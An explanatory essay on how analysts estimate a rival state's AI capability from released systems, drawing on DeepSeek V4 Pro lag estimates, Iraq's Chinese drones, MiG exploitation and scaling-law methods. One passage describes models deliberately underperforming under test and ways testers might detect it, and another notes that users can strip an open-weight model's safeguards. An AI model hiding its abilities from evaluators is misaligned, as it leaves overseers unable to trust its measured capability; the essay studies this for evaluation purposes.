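# Estimating a rival's AI capabilities from systems deployed in third-party hands

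## What analysts see and what they want to know

Governments base much of their assessment of a rival's artificial intelligence on systems that the rival's companies and armed forces have sold, published, lent or lost to others. Military intelligence has studied missiles and aircraft this way for decades. Analysts have more evidence to examine with AI, because anyone with an internet connection can now download some of the strongest models a rival's companies have built.

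In April 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 Pro, a large language model whose files anyone may copy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, ran V4 Pro on cloud servers and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) read DeepSeek's own test scores as showing a gap of only about two months. DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), had put its reasoning roughly three to six months behind the frontier.

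All of these figures are estimates of a capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival model that performs equally well. The size of the lag therefore depends on which older model the analyst treats as equal. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, an OpenAI model then about eight months old. DeepSeek's scores put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. The two estimates differed by a factor of four, although nobody disputed which files were being tested.

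### The item, the maker and the state

Even if the eight-month figure is right, it describes only V4 Pro, the model CAISI examined. A reader may want to know what DeepSeek can build, which may be better than what it publishes. A defence ministry will probably care most about what the Chinese state can field at scale, in working units with trained people. Commentary tends to conflate the three ("China is eight months behind"), although each needs some evidence that the others do not.

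A maker's capabilities are hard to estimate because it may have systems it has not released. Carlos Perez, director of security intelligence at the firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China operates models it does not offer to the public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. As for the state, the same article argues that a lead of a few months means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, added that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever has the operational data and the links to command systems, and is willing to use AI in real work. If he is right, a state with the weaker model could field the stronger force, which tests of downloaded files can neither confirm nor rule out.

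Iraq's Chinese drones show how much the answers can differ. Iraq acquired more than ten CH-4s, armed drones roughly similar to the American Predator, and unveiled them in October 2015. At the end of June 2019, only one was fully fit for missions, according to a US inspector general's report cited in The War Zone's *Only One Of Iraq's Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable* (2019). The report attributed this to maintenance problems. The National Interest's *You Get What You Pay for with China's CH-4 Drones* quickly concluded that the drones were low in both price and quality.

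That view has some support, since other buyers were unhappy too and Jordan put its own CH-4s up for sale. But Janes' *US-led coalition says only one Iraqi CH-4 UAV fully operable* reports that the inspector general also found trouble with other drones in Iraq's inventory, and The Jerusalem Post's *Maintenance failures are keeping Iraq's drones grounded* names the American-made ScanEagle among them. Two years later, Binnie (2021) reported that the CH-4s had not flown since September 2019 because they were waiting for parts from China, while Iraq's Russian-made Su-25 attack aircraft stood idle for lack of parts and money. The common factor among these American, Russian and Chinese aircraft is their owner, Iraq.

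Iraq's defence ministry credited the CH-4 with a large role in the war against the Islamic State, and after a 2021 contract with the manufacturer it showed an armed CH-4 taking off again, as Janes reported. The ministry also gave a different reason for the idle years, saying it had put the drones in storage in 2017 because of their age. Defense Mirror's *Iraq Acquires Chinese CH-5 Killer Drones* describes the manufacturer's successor to the CH-4, the CH-5, and Shafaq News' *Iraq tests Chinese strike drone at Ain Al-Asad after Coalition exit* (2026) reported that Iraq had test-fired one, with what the defence ministry described as high precision. In December 2019, while Iraq's fleet sat unused, The War Zone's *CH-4* coverage included satellite images of a broad display of China's own operational and experimental combat drones. The display does not prove that China could field those drones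 in numbers, but the count of airworthy CH-4s in Iraq has almost no bearing on whether it could.

### How AI reaches third parties

A third party here is anyone other than the maker or the analyst's own side who holds, runs or uses the system. Exports are the oldest way for systems to reach third parties. Weapons can also change hands when a state breaks up. Moldova inherited Soviet MiG-29 fighters when the Soviet Union dissolved. *NASIC provides vital scientific, technical intelligence solutions* (Lauderback, 2014) recounts that the United States bought 21 of them from Moldova in October 1997, partly to keep them from an emerging enemy and partly to study the aircraft and its components. Intelligence services call such work foreign materiel exploitation. They acquire a foreign system and take it apart or test it to learn what it can do. One caution is that a maker may sell foreigners an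 export version, which is often weaker than the one its own forces keep.

States also give weapons to proxies, armed groups that they support but that fight under their own names. Analysts may then have no sale to trace and no cooperative owner, and may have to work from wreckage. If the weapon is a drone with AI aboard, its software may or may not survive on a computer in the debris.

Language models are easier to move, because a model is essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 49 billion of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that it processes at one step. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and change its weights. DeepSeek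 put them on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a licence that ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* calls highly permissive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without further contact with the company.

They can also alter it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of examples, so that its weights shift without anyone having to start again. Makers do this themselves as a matter of course. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one unified model to reproduce what the specialists did. The gains can be large. Z.ai, another Chinese company, improved the coding and agentic work of its GLM-5.3 model solely by fine-tuning the previous version, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. (Agentic work is work in which a model carries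 out a task over many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

A derivative is a model that an outsider has trained further, merged or compressed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. A programmer who finds that model impressive can't easily tell how much of its ability comes from the Chinese training and how much from Cursor's additions.

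The remaining route is a hosted service, in which the model runs on the operator's computers. People use it through a website or phone app, and programmers use it through an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. DeepSeek opened all of these channels for V4 when it released the weights. Customers see only the model's outputs, and the operator can change the model, its standing instructions or its filters without notice. Any company can host an open-weight model, so two services offering "DeepSeek V4" may also run it with different settings.

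### Scores, and the software around a model

Most claims about models rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or bugs to fix in a computer program, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is normally the share of tasks the model gets right. Fixed tasks make models comparable, but a company chooses which benchmarks to report, and a public benchmark may end up in later models' training data. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell short of its advertised standing mainly on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which are not public.

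A model's score depends on its scaffolding and computing budget as well as its weights. Scaffolding is the software that gives the model instructions, lets it run programs or search files, feeds the results back and controls when it stops. The computing budget matters because current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and more writing often produces better answers. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash, a sibling of V4 Pro with less than a fifth as many parameters, achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. CAISI says its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', and it suspects the cause is differences in instructions, scaffolding and budget.

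Testers distinguish performance, which is what a system did on one occasion, from capability, which is the best it can do at a task under favourable conditions. They can observe only performance and must infer capability from it, so a poor set-up will lead them to underestimate capability.

### Three sources of error

The maker chooses what to release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so for a time the company had a stronger model than outsiders could detect from its released files. ChinaTalk describes a wider shift away from open release among Chinese laboratories, which would make such gaps more common. Holding models back leads analysts to underrate the maker, while publishing only selected scores makes a released model look better than it is, and a company can do both in the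 same week.

Recipients modify the systems they receive. A modified model may be better than the original at programming and worse at everything else. A client may fit foreign weapons to an imported drone. NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, also points out that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist ordinary attempts to trick the model. So the misuse analysts observe may involve behaviour that the maker tried to prevent, and strong performance may owe a good deal to changes made by someone unknown to them.

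Observed performance depends on the users' skill as well as the quality of the system. Iraq's CH-4s are a clear example of this user confounding. It also affects laboratory tests, because testers are users too. To rule out its own mistakes, CAISI first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a public set of science questions. Analysts who have the system can repeat such checks, but those who can only count another air force's sorties have to estimate how good its mechanics are.

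### Who makes the estimates, and what rests on them

In the United States, defence technical intelligence organisations analyse foreign weapons. The National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) in Ohio produces engineering-level analysis of air, space, missile and cyber threats. Its purposes include driving the acquisition of weapon systems and informing defence policy, according to NASIC's *National Air and Space Intelligence Center*. The mission of a sister organisation, the Missile and Space Intelligence Center (MSIC), is technical and foundational analysis of foreign weapon systems, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *MSIC Overview* (2025).

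For AI models, the task has gone to newer and much smaller bodies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced CAISI as the successor to the US AI Safety Institute and told it to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The government has since renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that mandate almost word for word. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the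 centre lacks the resources for the work the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it.

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also makes estimates, as do independent groups such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. They disagree even on whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing. CAISI's report on V4 Pro showed it growing. The Decoder compared this with Artificial Analysis's index, which showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 UK AISI found the leading Chinese open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's next published test also suggests that the gap is narrowing. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026,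 similar to an American model from December 2025. A political bias would not easily explain that result, though two CAISI tests are weak evidence of a trend.

Analysts need to estimate different things for different decisions. Congress has barred the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, a decision about a product and the company that operates it. Export controls on chips depend on what AI developers could build with more computing power. As of The Cipher Brief's article, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 processors, but no chips had arrived. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* linked estimates of a Chinese lag of up to nine months to tighter controls and to American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Weapons programmes and war plans depend on what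 the rival state can field. Estimates also inform diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the May 2026 talks in Beijing that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead.

A future treaty would rely even more on such tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that countries may want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. They list making sure that the right model is being tested as one of the main difficulties. They propose checking, inside secure hardware, that the code and weights under evaluation match those in training or in use. This check requires the inspected country's cooperation, which an analyst working from a public download does not have.

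## When an observation can reveal the maker's capability

An analyst who has only seen a system at work in someone else's hands has to reason backwards, from what the system did to what its maker could have built. A simple equation lists what lies between the two:

*observed performance = maker's best − what the maker withholds + modification + the user's effect + chance*

Performance here means a score on a specific task, such as the share of software bugs a model fixes. The maker's best is the highest score its own people could have achieved at the time with anything the maker had. The amount withheld cannot be negative, because a maker cannot release more than it has. Modification is anything anyone changed after the system left the maker, and it can raise or lower the score. The user's effect can also raise or lower it, and includes training and maintenance for a drone, or instructions,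 scaffolding and computing budget for a language model. Chance is the variation in the score that comes from which occasions the analyst happened to see.

The plus and minus signs are a simplification. A poor user probably lowers a good system's score more than a bad system's, because the bad system has fewer points to lose. The equation is still useful as a checklist, because an analyst who treats a score as a direct measure of the maker's capability assumes that the other four terms are zero or cancel out.

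### What a success establishes

If nobody improved the system after it left the maker, the user handled it no better than the maker would have, and luck played little part, then the maker's best is at least as high as the observed score. The analyst can establish this lower bound without knowing what the maker kept back, because anything withheld could only raise the true figure.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the same reasoning to tests of AI models. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. They add that success may not show much about what the model can do beyond that task. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may do better or worse in real attacks. One reason to expect a difference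 is that a company can train for any task specified precisely enough to serve as a benchmark (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

Luck matters most when someone has selected the evidence. A system that succeeds 40% of the time has only about a 1.2% chance of succeeding at least eight times in ten attempts. But if fifty users each make ten attempts and the analyst hears only about the best record, there is a 46% chance that it shows at least eight successes. Armed forces and companies both publicise their best results, so the analyst needs to know how many attempts those results were selected from.

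The lower bound also fails if a third party added the ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case involving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. The model initially exploited only 5% of a common type of flaw called a buffer overflow. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The weights were OpenAI's throughout, so the higher score is a fair lower bound on what those weights can do with good scaffolding. It is a lower bound on OpenAI's own capability only if OpenAI could have written comparable scaffolding. OpenAI very likely could have, but it is harder to credit a drone's maker with a client's better camera or private archive of target images.

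A user with several models can also achieve a score that none of the makers could. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and found that always picking the right model for each question would produce 54% fewer errors than using the best single model on each benchmark. The reduction was 82% when the selector could also choose among repeated answers from the same model. These figures are a ceiling that real users will not reach, because they assume a selector that already knows which answer is correct. Users can get closest in work such as programming, where they can run each answer and see whether it works.

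The bound can also fail when the maker borrows from others. A drone company may depend on a foreign engine, and an AI company may have trained its model on a competitor's outputs (distillation). The observed performance then shows what the maker can deliver as long as it can keep borrowing, but not what it could build if it were cut off, which is what an official designing export controls wants to know. A borrowed ability is therefore still evidence for an air force planning against next year's drones, though it may mislead someone estimating how advanced the rival's own engineering is.

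### Why a failure establishes much less

A low score for the released system does not set an upper bound on the maker's capability. Under the equation, it may mean either that the maker's best is low or that the maker withheld a lot, and examining the released system more carefully doesn't limit how much the maker could have withheld.

An analyst who can observe only an item's behaviour cannot set an upper bound even on that item's own capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, since more training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with it might reveal more. A tester who stopped at GPT-4 Turbo's first result would have underestimated the model by a factor of twenty.

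The problem is worse when an analyst compares makers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, cites work by METR, which tests AI models. METR found that on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to get the best out of a model) made a much larger difference than moving from one model version to another. An analyst who watches a good user of one maker's model and a poor user of another's could therefore rank the two makers in the wrong order.

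More computing power can help separate the explanations, but only partly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers plot success against the amount of text a model has processed, instead of reporting one score at one budget. If the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is too low. A flat curve may reflect either a real limit or a set-up that fails to use the extra computing. The paper also warns that a fixed budget can hide improvements in how newer models use additional computing, so the measured gap between two makers may depend on the budget.

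*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends looking for a model's best performance instead of its average. Testers would give the model a few long, realistic tasks and step in when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a broken server or a website's check for bots. The paper describes the result as an upper bound on what agents can achieve, but it is still a lower bound on the maker's capability, because someone else might get more out of the model. The distinction between average and best also applies to weapons, since a fleet's average performance includes sorties cancelled for lack of spare parts.

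A system may also underperform on purpose, because its maker trained it to or because the model itself behaves differently under test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses this mathematically. If a model can draw every distinction that its tester draws, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Pushing the model harder then doesn't help, but a tester that can draw finer distinctions might. The paper also predicts that adding random noise to the weights should make a concealing model return to its unconcealed answers, which would be a useful check on a downloaded model if confirmed. Barnett and Thiergart discuss another remedy, fine-tuning the model on the suspect task until it stops holding back. They think this might work for abilities that humans can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws, but that it fails for abilities humans don't have, because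 there are no examples to train on.

An upper bound on the maker's capability therefore needs evidence about the maker, such as how many chips it has, what it spends and which models its own staff use. Scher and Thiergart suggest using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews to learn about secret AI projects. This evidence has its own weaknesses, but unlike further tests of the released system, it can help estimate how much capability the maker is withholding.

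### A worked example

An example shows how much the user's skill matters. Suppose a strong maker's system succeeds at a task 80% of the time and a weak maker's 40%, and an unskilled user halves either rate. The analyst doesn't know whether the maker is strong or whether the user is skilled, and starts with even odds on each, so the four combinations are equally likely. The analyst then sees four successes in ten attempts.

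The success rate determines the chance of exactly four successes in ten. Bayes' rule then divides the probability among the four combinations in proportion to how likely each one made that record.

| Maker and user | Success rate | Chance of four in ten | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong maker, skilled user | 80% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Strong maker, unskilled user | 40% | 25.1% | 42% |
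| Weak maker, skilled user | 40% | 25.1% | 42% |
| Weak maker, unskilled user | 20% | 8.8% | 15% |

The two combinations with a strong maker now have a total probability of 43%, down from 50% at the start, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about the maker's capability from ten observations of a mediocre system. If the analyst had known the user's skill, the same observations would have lowered the probability of a strong maker to about 2% for a skilled user or raised it to 74% for an unskilled one.

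More attempts by the same user make the analyst surer of the success rate but don't reveal whether the maker is strong. If the user continues to succeed 40% of the time, the probability of a strong maker is 47% after twenty attempts and almost exactly back to 50% after fifty. The longer record rules out a strong maker with a skilled user, who would have done better, and a weak maker with an unskilled user, who would have done worse. The two remaining combinations both predict a 40% success rate, so more attempts by this user can't distinguish them.

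Observing different users helps. If every attempt comes from a different user and half of all users are skilled, a strong maker's system will succeed about 60% of the time and a weak maker's about 30%. Over a hundred attempts, those records are hard to confuse. An analyst who does not know what share of the users are skilled should look at the best ones. In this example, no user of the weak system can sustain an 80% success rate, so one user who does so over a long record shows that the maker is strong. The users must be independent, though. Ten crews that trained at the same school and depend on the same spare-parts depot may all have the same weakness, in which case observing all ten is little more informative than observing one.

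A controlled test works because the tester chooses who operates the system. CAISI's check against DeepSeek's published score in effect provided evidence that CAISI was a skilled user. An analyst who cannot obtain the system can look at how well its user handles other equipment, such as Iraq's American and Russian aircraft.

High scores are more informative. Eight successes in ten would raise the probability of a strong maker to 97%, even if the analyst knew nothing about the user, because a weak system would rarely do that well. But this assumes that nobody has improved the system. If there is one chance in ten that a third party has upgraded a weak maker's system to an 80% success rate, the probability falls to 82%. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 50%, and the analyst learns nothing about the maker from the successes. Such upgrades are rare for some equipment and routine for open-weight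 models, so analysts should check that an assumption that holds for one also holds for the other.

### When makers show what they have

The maker chooses how much capability to withhold, often with rivals in mind, and political scientists have studied how states make that choice. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) examines military capabilities that depend on secrecy. An earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), contrasts these with ordinary weapons. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but alleged American cyber and electronic techniques for disabling North Korean missiles might not, because North Korea could fix the weaknesses they exploit. Secrecy helps prevent such fixes, but a capability that nobody knows about doesn't deter anyone.

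Most earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that in a long peacetime competition they sometimes do, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond to it. A state is more likely to reveal a capability it could replace when it doubts that the adversary can produce a countermeasure, and more likely to hide an irreplaceable one that the adversary could easily defeat.

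The 2017 essay gives an example of each choice. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily, and Washington did not reveal the programme to them. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its procedures.

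*Conceal or Reveal?* tests the theory mainly through an extended case study of Cold War submarine hunting, and reports that the case confirms the theory's predictions. According to the essay, the United States was highly successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines during the 1960s, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. The case is good evidence that states weigh an adversary's likely response, but weaker evidence for a general rule, because it covers a single field and parts of the record, such as CANOPY WING, rest on allegations.

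States can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed it misleading technical information about them. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Soviet analysts who correctly concluded that the aircraft could evade radar may still have been misled about how the aircraft did so. An observer can therefore have a sound lower bound on a rival's performance and a false account of the engineering behind it.

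A system's appearance can also mislead observers about its maker's capability. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet designers crowded the upper decks with missiles, guns and antennae, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull, out of sight, so the American ships looked weaker although they were better. Holmes also objects to Green and Long's use of "capability" for a piece of hardware, when the Pentagon defines it as the ability to complete a task. The distinction matters because a system kept entirely secret may perform badly if its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions. A maker's best withheld system is therefore an uncertain guide to what the state could field.

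If this theory carries over to AI, the systems that reach third parties would be a better guide to a rival's general AI skill than to its offensive cyber capability. General skill at programming or mathematics is not unique to one maker and keeps working after others learn of it, so a state has little military reason to hide it. But defenders can repair particular software flaws once they learn of them, so a state would have strong reason to hide a model containing knowledge of undisclosed flaws.

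A company may have its own reasons to release a weak version of its product, such as an arms maker's export version. It may want to protect sales of a better version or deny competitors something to study, or it may be concerned about misuse, which was Z.ai's reason for holding back GLM-5.3. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate another consideration, the risk that technology spreads. This risk is greatest for an open-weight model, because the maker hands over the product itself.

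Makers and states also have reasons to advertise strength. Customers and investors reward it, and it can influence a rival's spending. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that concealment delays an adversary's response, while partial disclosure can provoke the adversary into spending on countermeasures to something it only half understands. An article in War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as successful uses of this approach against the Soviet Union. Such advertising inflates an analyst's estimate if the analyst has no other evidence. A false claim is much riskier when the maker publishes the weights, because anyone can test it.

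Any strong maker can release a weak system, but a weak maker can release a strong one only by borrowing. In the worked example, suppose a strong maker releases a weakened version half the time, and this version succeeds 40% of the time in skilled hands. Four successes in ten attempts in a controlled test then leave the probability of a strong maker at 34%, rather than the 2% calculated earlier. Further testing can't push this probability below one-third if the system keeps succeeding 40% of the time, because controlled tests account for the user's effect on the results but not for the maker's choice of what to release.

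### Inferring capability from deployment

Scher and Thiergart's paper on verifying AI treaties says that it "may be relatively easy" to infer the approximate capability level of deployed AI systems. An observer could look at the systems' effect on the economy, see how much work has been automated, or interact with them directly.

The claim depends on Scher and Thiergart's stated assumption that powerful systems will probably be widely deployed because they could bring enormous economic benefits. This assumption is reasonable for a company that needs revenue, but less so for a state laboratory or a company that gains most from using its systems itself. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that two key uses of advanced systems, cyber operations and the development of further AI, may be hard to detect, and that systems a developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor.

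Of their three kinds of evidence, interacting with a system is by far the most direct, and it can produce a usable lower bound within days. Even so, "approximate" estimates can vary widely, as the competing estimates of V4 Pro's lag showed. Economic impact is a much weaker guide, because it depends on how quickly firms adopt a system, what they pay for it and how well they use it. As in the worked example, but with a whole country as the user, a strong model in an economy that adopts it slowly and a weaker model in one that adopts it eagerly could leave similar traces in the statistics.

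Scher and Thiergart point to observational scaling laws as a way to move from scattered observations to a general estimate. They propose similar research that would use information about deployment, but they do not cite a finished tool for doing this.

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its scale, usually the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers normally find one by training the same design at several sizes. This is expensive, and the result applies only to that design. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the expense by using about 100 existing models.

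The researchers began with a table of scores for 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models built to the same recipe at different sizes. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of test scores that explain most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Models that scored well on one test mostly scored well on the others, so a few numbers could summarise each model's scores.

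Within a family, the main combination rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues then used the three numbers to predict success on harder tasks with a formula of this form:

*success on the hard task = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)*

S₁ to S₃ are the model's scores on the three combinations, w₁ to w₃ are weights fitted to the data, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

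To test whether the formula could predict new results, Ruan and colleagues fitted it on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. In their standard split, they fitted it on 47 models trained with no more computation than Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. In a separate test on agentic tasks, a fit on models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, and programming skill contributed much of the prediction. They also published predictions in advance, which held up on models released over the following months. Fitting the formula on 12 well-chosen models was almost as accurate as using all 47.

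An analyst could use this to predict how a rival's model would do on an expensive test from its results on a few cheap ones, without knowing how much computation went into training the model. Ruan and colleagues also convert a model's capability into the amount of computation a reference family such as Llama 2 would need to match it. This resembles a capability lag measured in computing power instead of months.

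The method has limits that matter more for intelligence work than for its original purpose. It does not correct for contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, so if a maker trained on the standard tests, the method would overpredict its model's performance on everything else. The study covered simple prompting and light scaffolding, but not fine-tuning or heavy computation when the model answers, both of which third parties now use routinely. Its models are also several generations old, so the fitted weights may no longer apply. The most important limit is that the method's inputs are benchmark scores. Predicting capability from traces of deployment, such as the number of jobs a system has automated, would also require a link between those traces and benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues did not try to establish.

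An analyst also cannot use the curve to infer a maker's resources from its model's capability, because model families differ in efficiency and can reach the same capability with very different amounts of computation. Microsoft's Phi models appeared far more efficient than the rest. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because Phi's developers used extra computation, which the comparison left out, to generate training text. An analyst who overlooked that computation would have mistaken its effect for a better training method. If another company's model had generated the text, part of Phi's capability would also have come from that company.

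## Taking apart captured and exported equipment

Analysts who can open a tank or an aircraft can measure whatever limits its performance, such as the thickness of its armour or the strength of its wings. These measurements can give them an upper limit on what the item can do, which they can't get by watching it at work. The limit holds for every user of that item, but it doesn't apply to what else its maker can build.

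### From a request to a report

The U.S. Army regulation *Army Foreign Material Exploitation Program* (1987) sets out how foreign materiel exploitation works. Each year a programme manager asks Army organisations which foreign items they need. The organisations also state which American project each item would help, when they need it and what they expect to gain. The manager checks whether the Army already holds the item, sets priorities and looks for a way to get one.

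A state can buy, capture or borrow a rival's equipment, and the lender often sets conditions. The National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space “Junk”* (2018), a guide to declassified records, describes how the CIA examined a Soviet Lunik spacecraft during a touring exhibition, reportedly in Mexico. When a Polish MiG-15 fighter landed in Denmark, the Danish government refused to allow flight tests and gave British and American specialists five days to finish a covert examination. Even when equipment is plentiful, much of it may go unanalysed. Over two years in the 1950s, one CIA office acquired 1,815 Soviet items, and specialists analysed 922 of them.

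Examiners begin by recording what they have. Without a formal work order, Army staff may only look at an item, photograph it and measure it without altering it. The full exploitation plan then covers examining the components, analyzing parts and materials in a laboratory, and evaluating the complete system. Examiners must account for every component they remove, and they need written consent to destroy anything unless the plan already provides for it. The consent requirement is sensible because the Army may have only one specimen.

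The next step is to test the equipment in use, where possible. The best-documented example is a MiG-21, a Soviet fighter. According to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, Captain Munir Radfa of the Iraqi Air Force flew it to Israel on 16 August 1966. The United States borrowed it from 23 January to 8 April 1968 for a project code-named Have Doughnut. American pilots made 102 flights on 40 days, totalling 77 hours, according to the official report quoted in Aviation Archives (2018).

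The pilots found faults that would have been hard to see from a distance. Lowery, in *Project Have Doughnut*, quotes the finding that the gunsight's aiming mark slid off the bottom of the windscreen when the pilot followed a target in a turn of more than three times the force of gravity. In flights against American aircraft, the MiG could briefly turn harder than the F-4 Phantom at any speed up to the MiG's structural limit, but the F-4 accelerated and climbed better. The Aviationist's *Declassified documents of MiG fighter jets testing activity at Area 51* (2013) reports that the testers advised F-111, F-105 and F-100 crews to avoid manoeuvring against it at all.

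Even an old aircraft can look formidable when skilled testers fly it. A Syrian pilot landed a MiG-17 in Israel by mistake in 1968, and the United States borrowed that aircraft too. Grey Dynamics' *FMEP* reports that every Navy pilot who flew against it lost his first engagement, and it credits the tactics that followed with raising the Navy's kill ratio against the MiG-17 from 2.75 to 8.33. The Navy also opened a new school for fighter pilots in those years, so the trials were probably only part of the cause.

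Finally, the examiners write a report. The draft is due within 60 working days, and they send urgent findings ahead of it by message. Under the Army regulation, these reports can't compare the item with American equipment unless the programme manager grants an exception. The background section of the exploitation plan must also leave out the item's source. This omission protects whoever supplied the item, but an analyst judging the maker needs to know whether the item was an export version.

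Programmes for examining foreign equipment can have small budgets. The U.S. Army requested $5.46 million for fiscal 2011 in its budget paper *Exploitation of Foreign Items* (2010), with about $1.85 million for acquiring items and $3.61 million for examining them. That is only one budget line of one service, and the total for all American programmes would be much larger.

### The MiG-25

The MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat, is the classic case of an aircraft that analysts first judged from a distance and later took apart. The Soviet Union built an interceptor version to shoot down high-flying bombers and a reconnaissance version that carried cameras. In 1971 Soviet crews flew the reconnaissance version from Egypt. Because the crews were Soviet, Western analysts did not have to allow for a client state's poor training or maintenance.

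However, they could see little except speed, height and distance. According to a popular account on Zona Militar, a defence forum, American defence chiefs otherwise knew the aircraft only from blurred satellite photographs. The same account says that the reconnaissance version, which carried neither missiles nor a targeting radar, could reach 3.2 times the speed of sound. According to MiGFlug's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-25 Foxbat*, a dash at that speed over the Sinai wrecked the engines. Neither source is strong. If the story is right, the radar track gave a sound lower bound on the aircraft's performance in a single flight but was a poor guide to what a squadron could do every week.

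On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, landed an interceptor at Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum. Eleven American specialists joined the Japanese examination. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) described the early results in a 24 September report, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) file. The team's plan included X-rays, metal samples, clay impressions of parts, stereo photographs and a sound recording of the engines. It also covered how hard the pilot had to work and what he could see.

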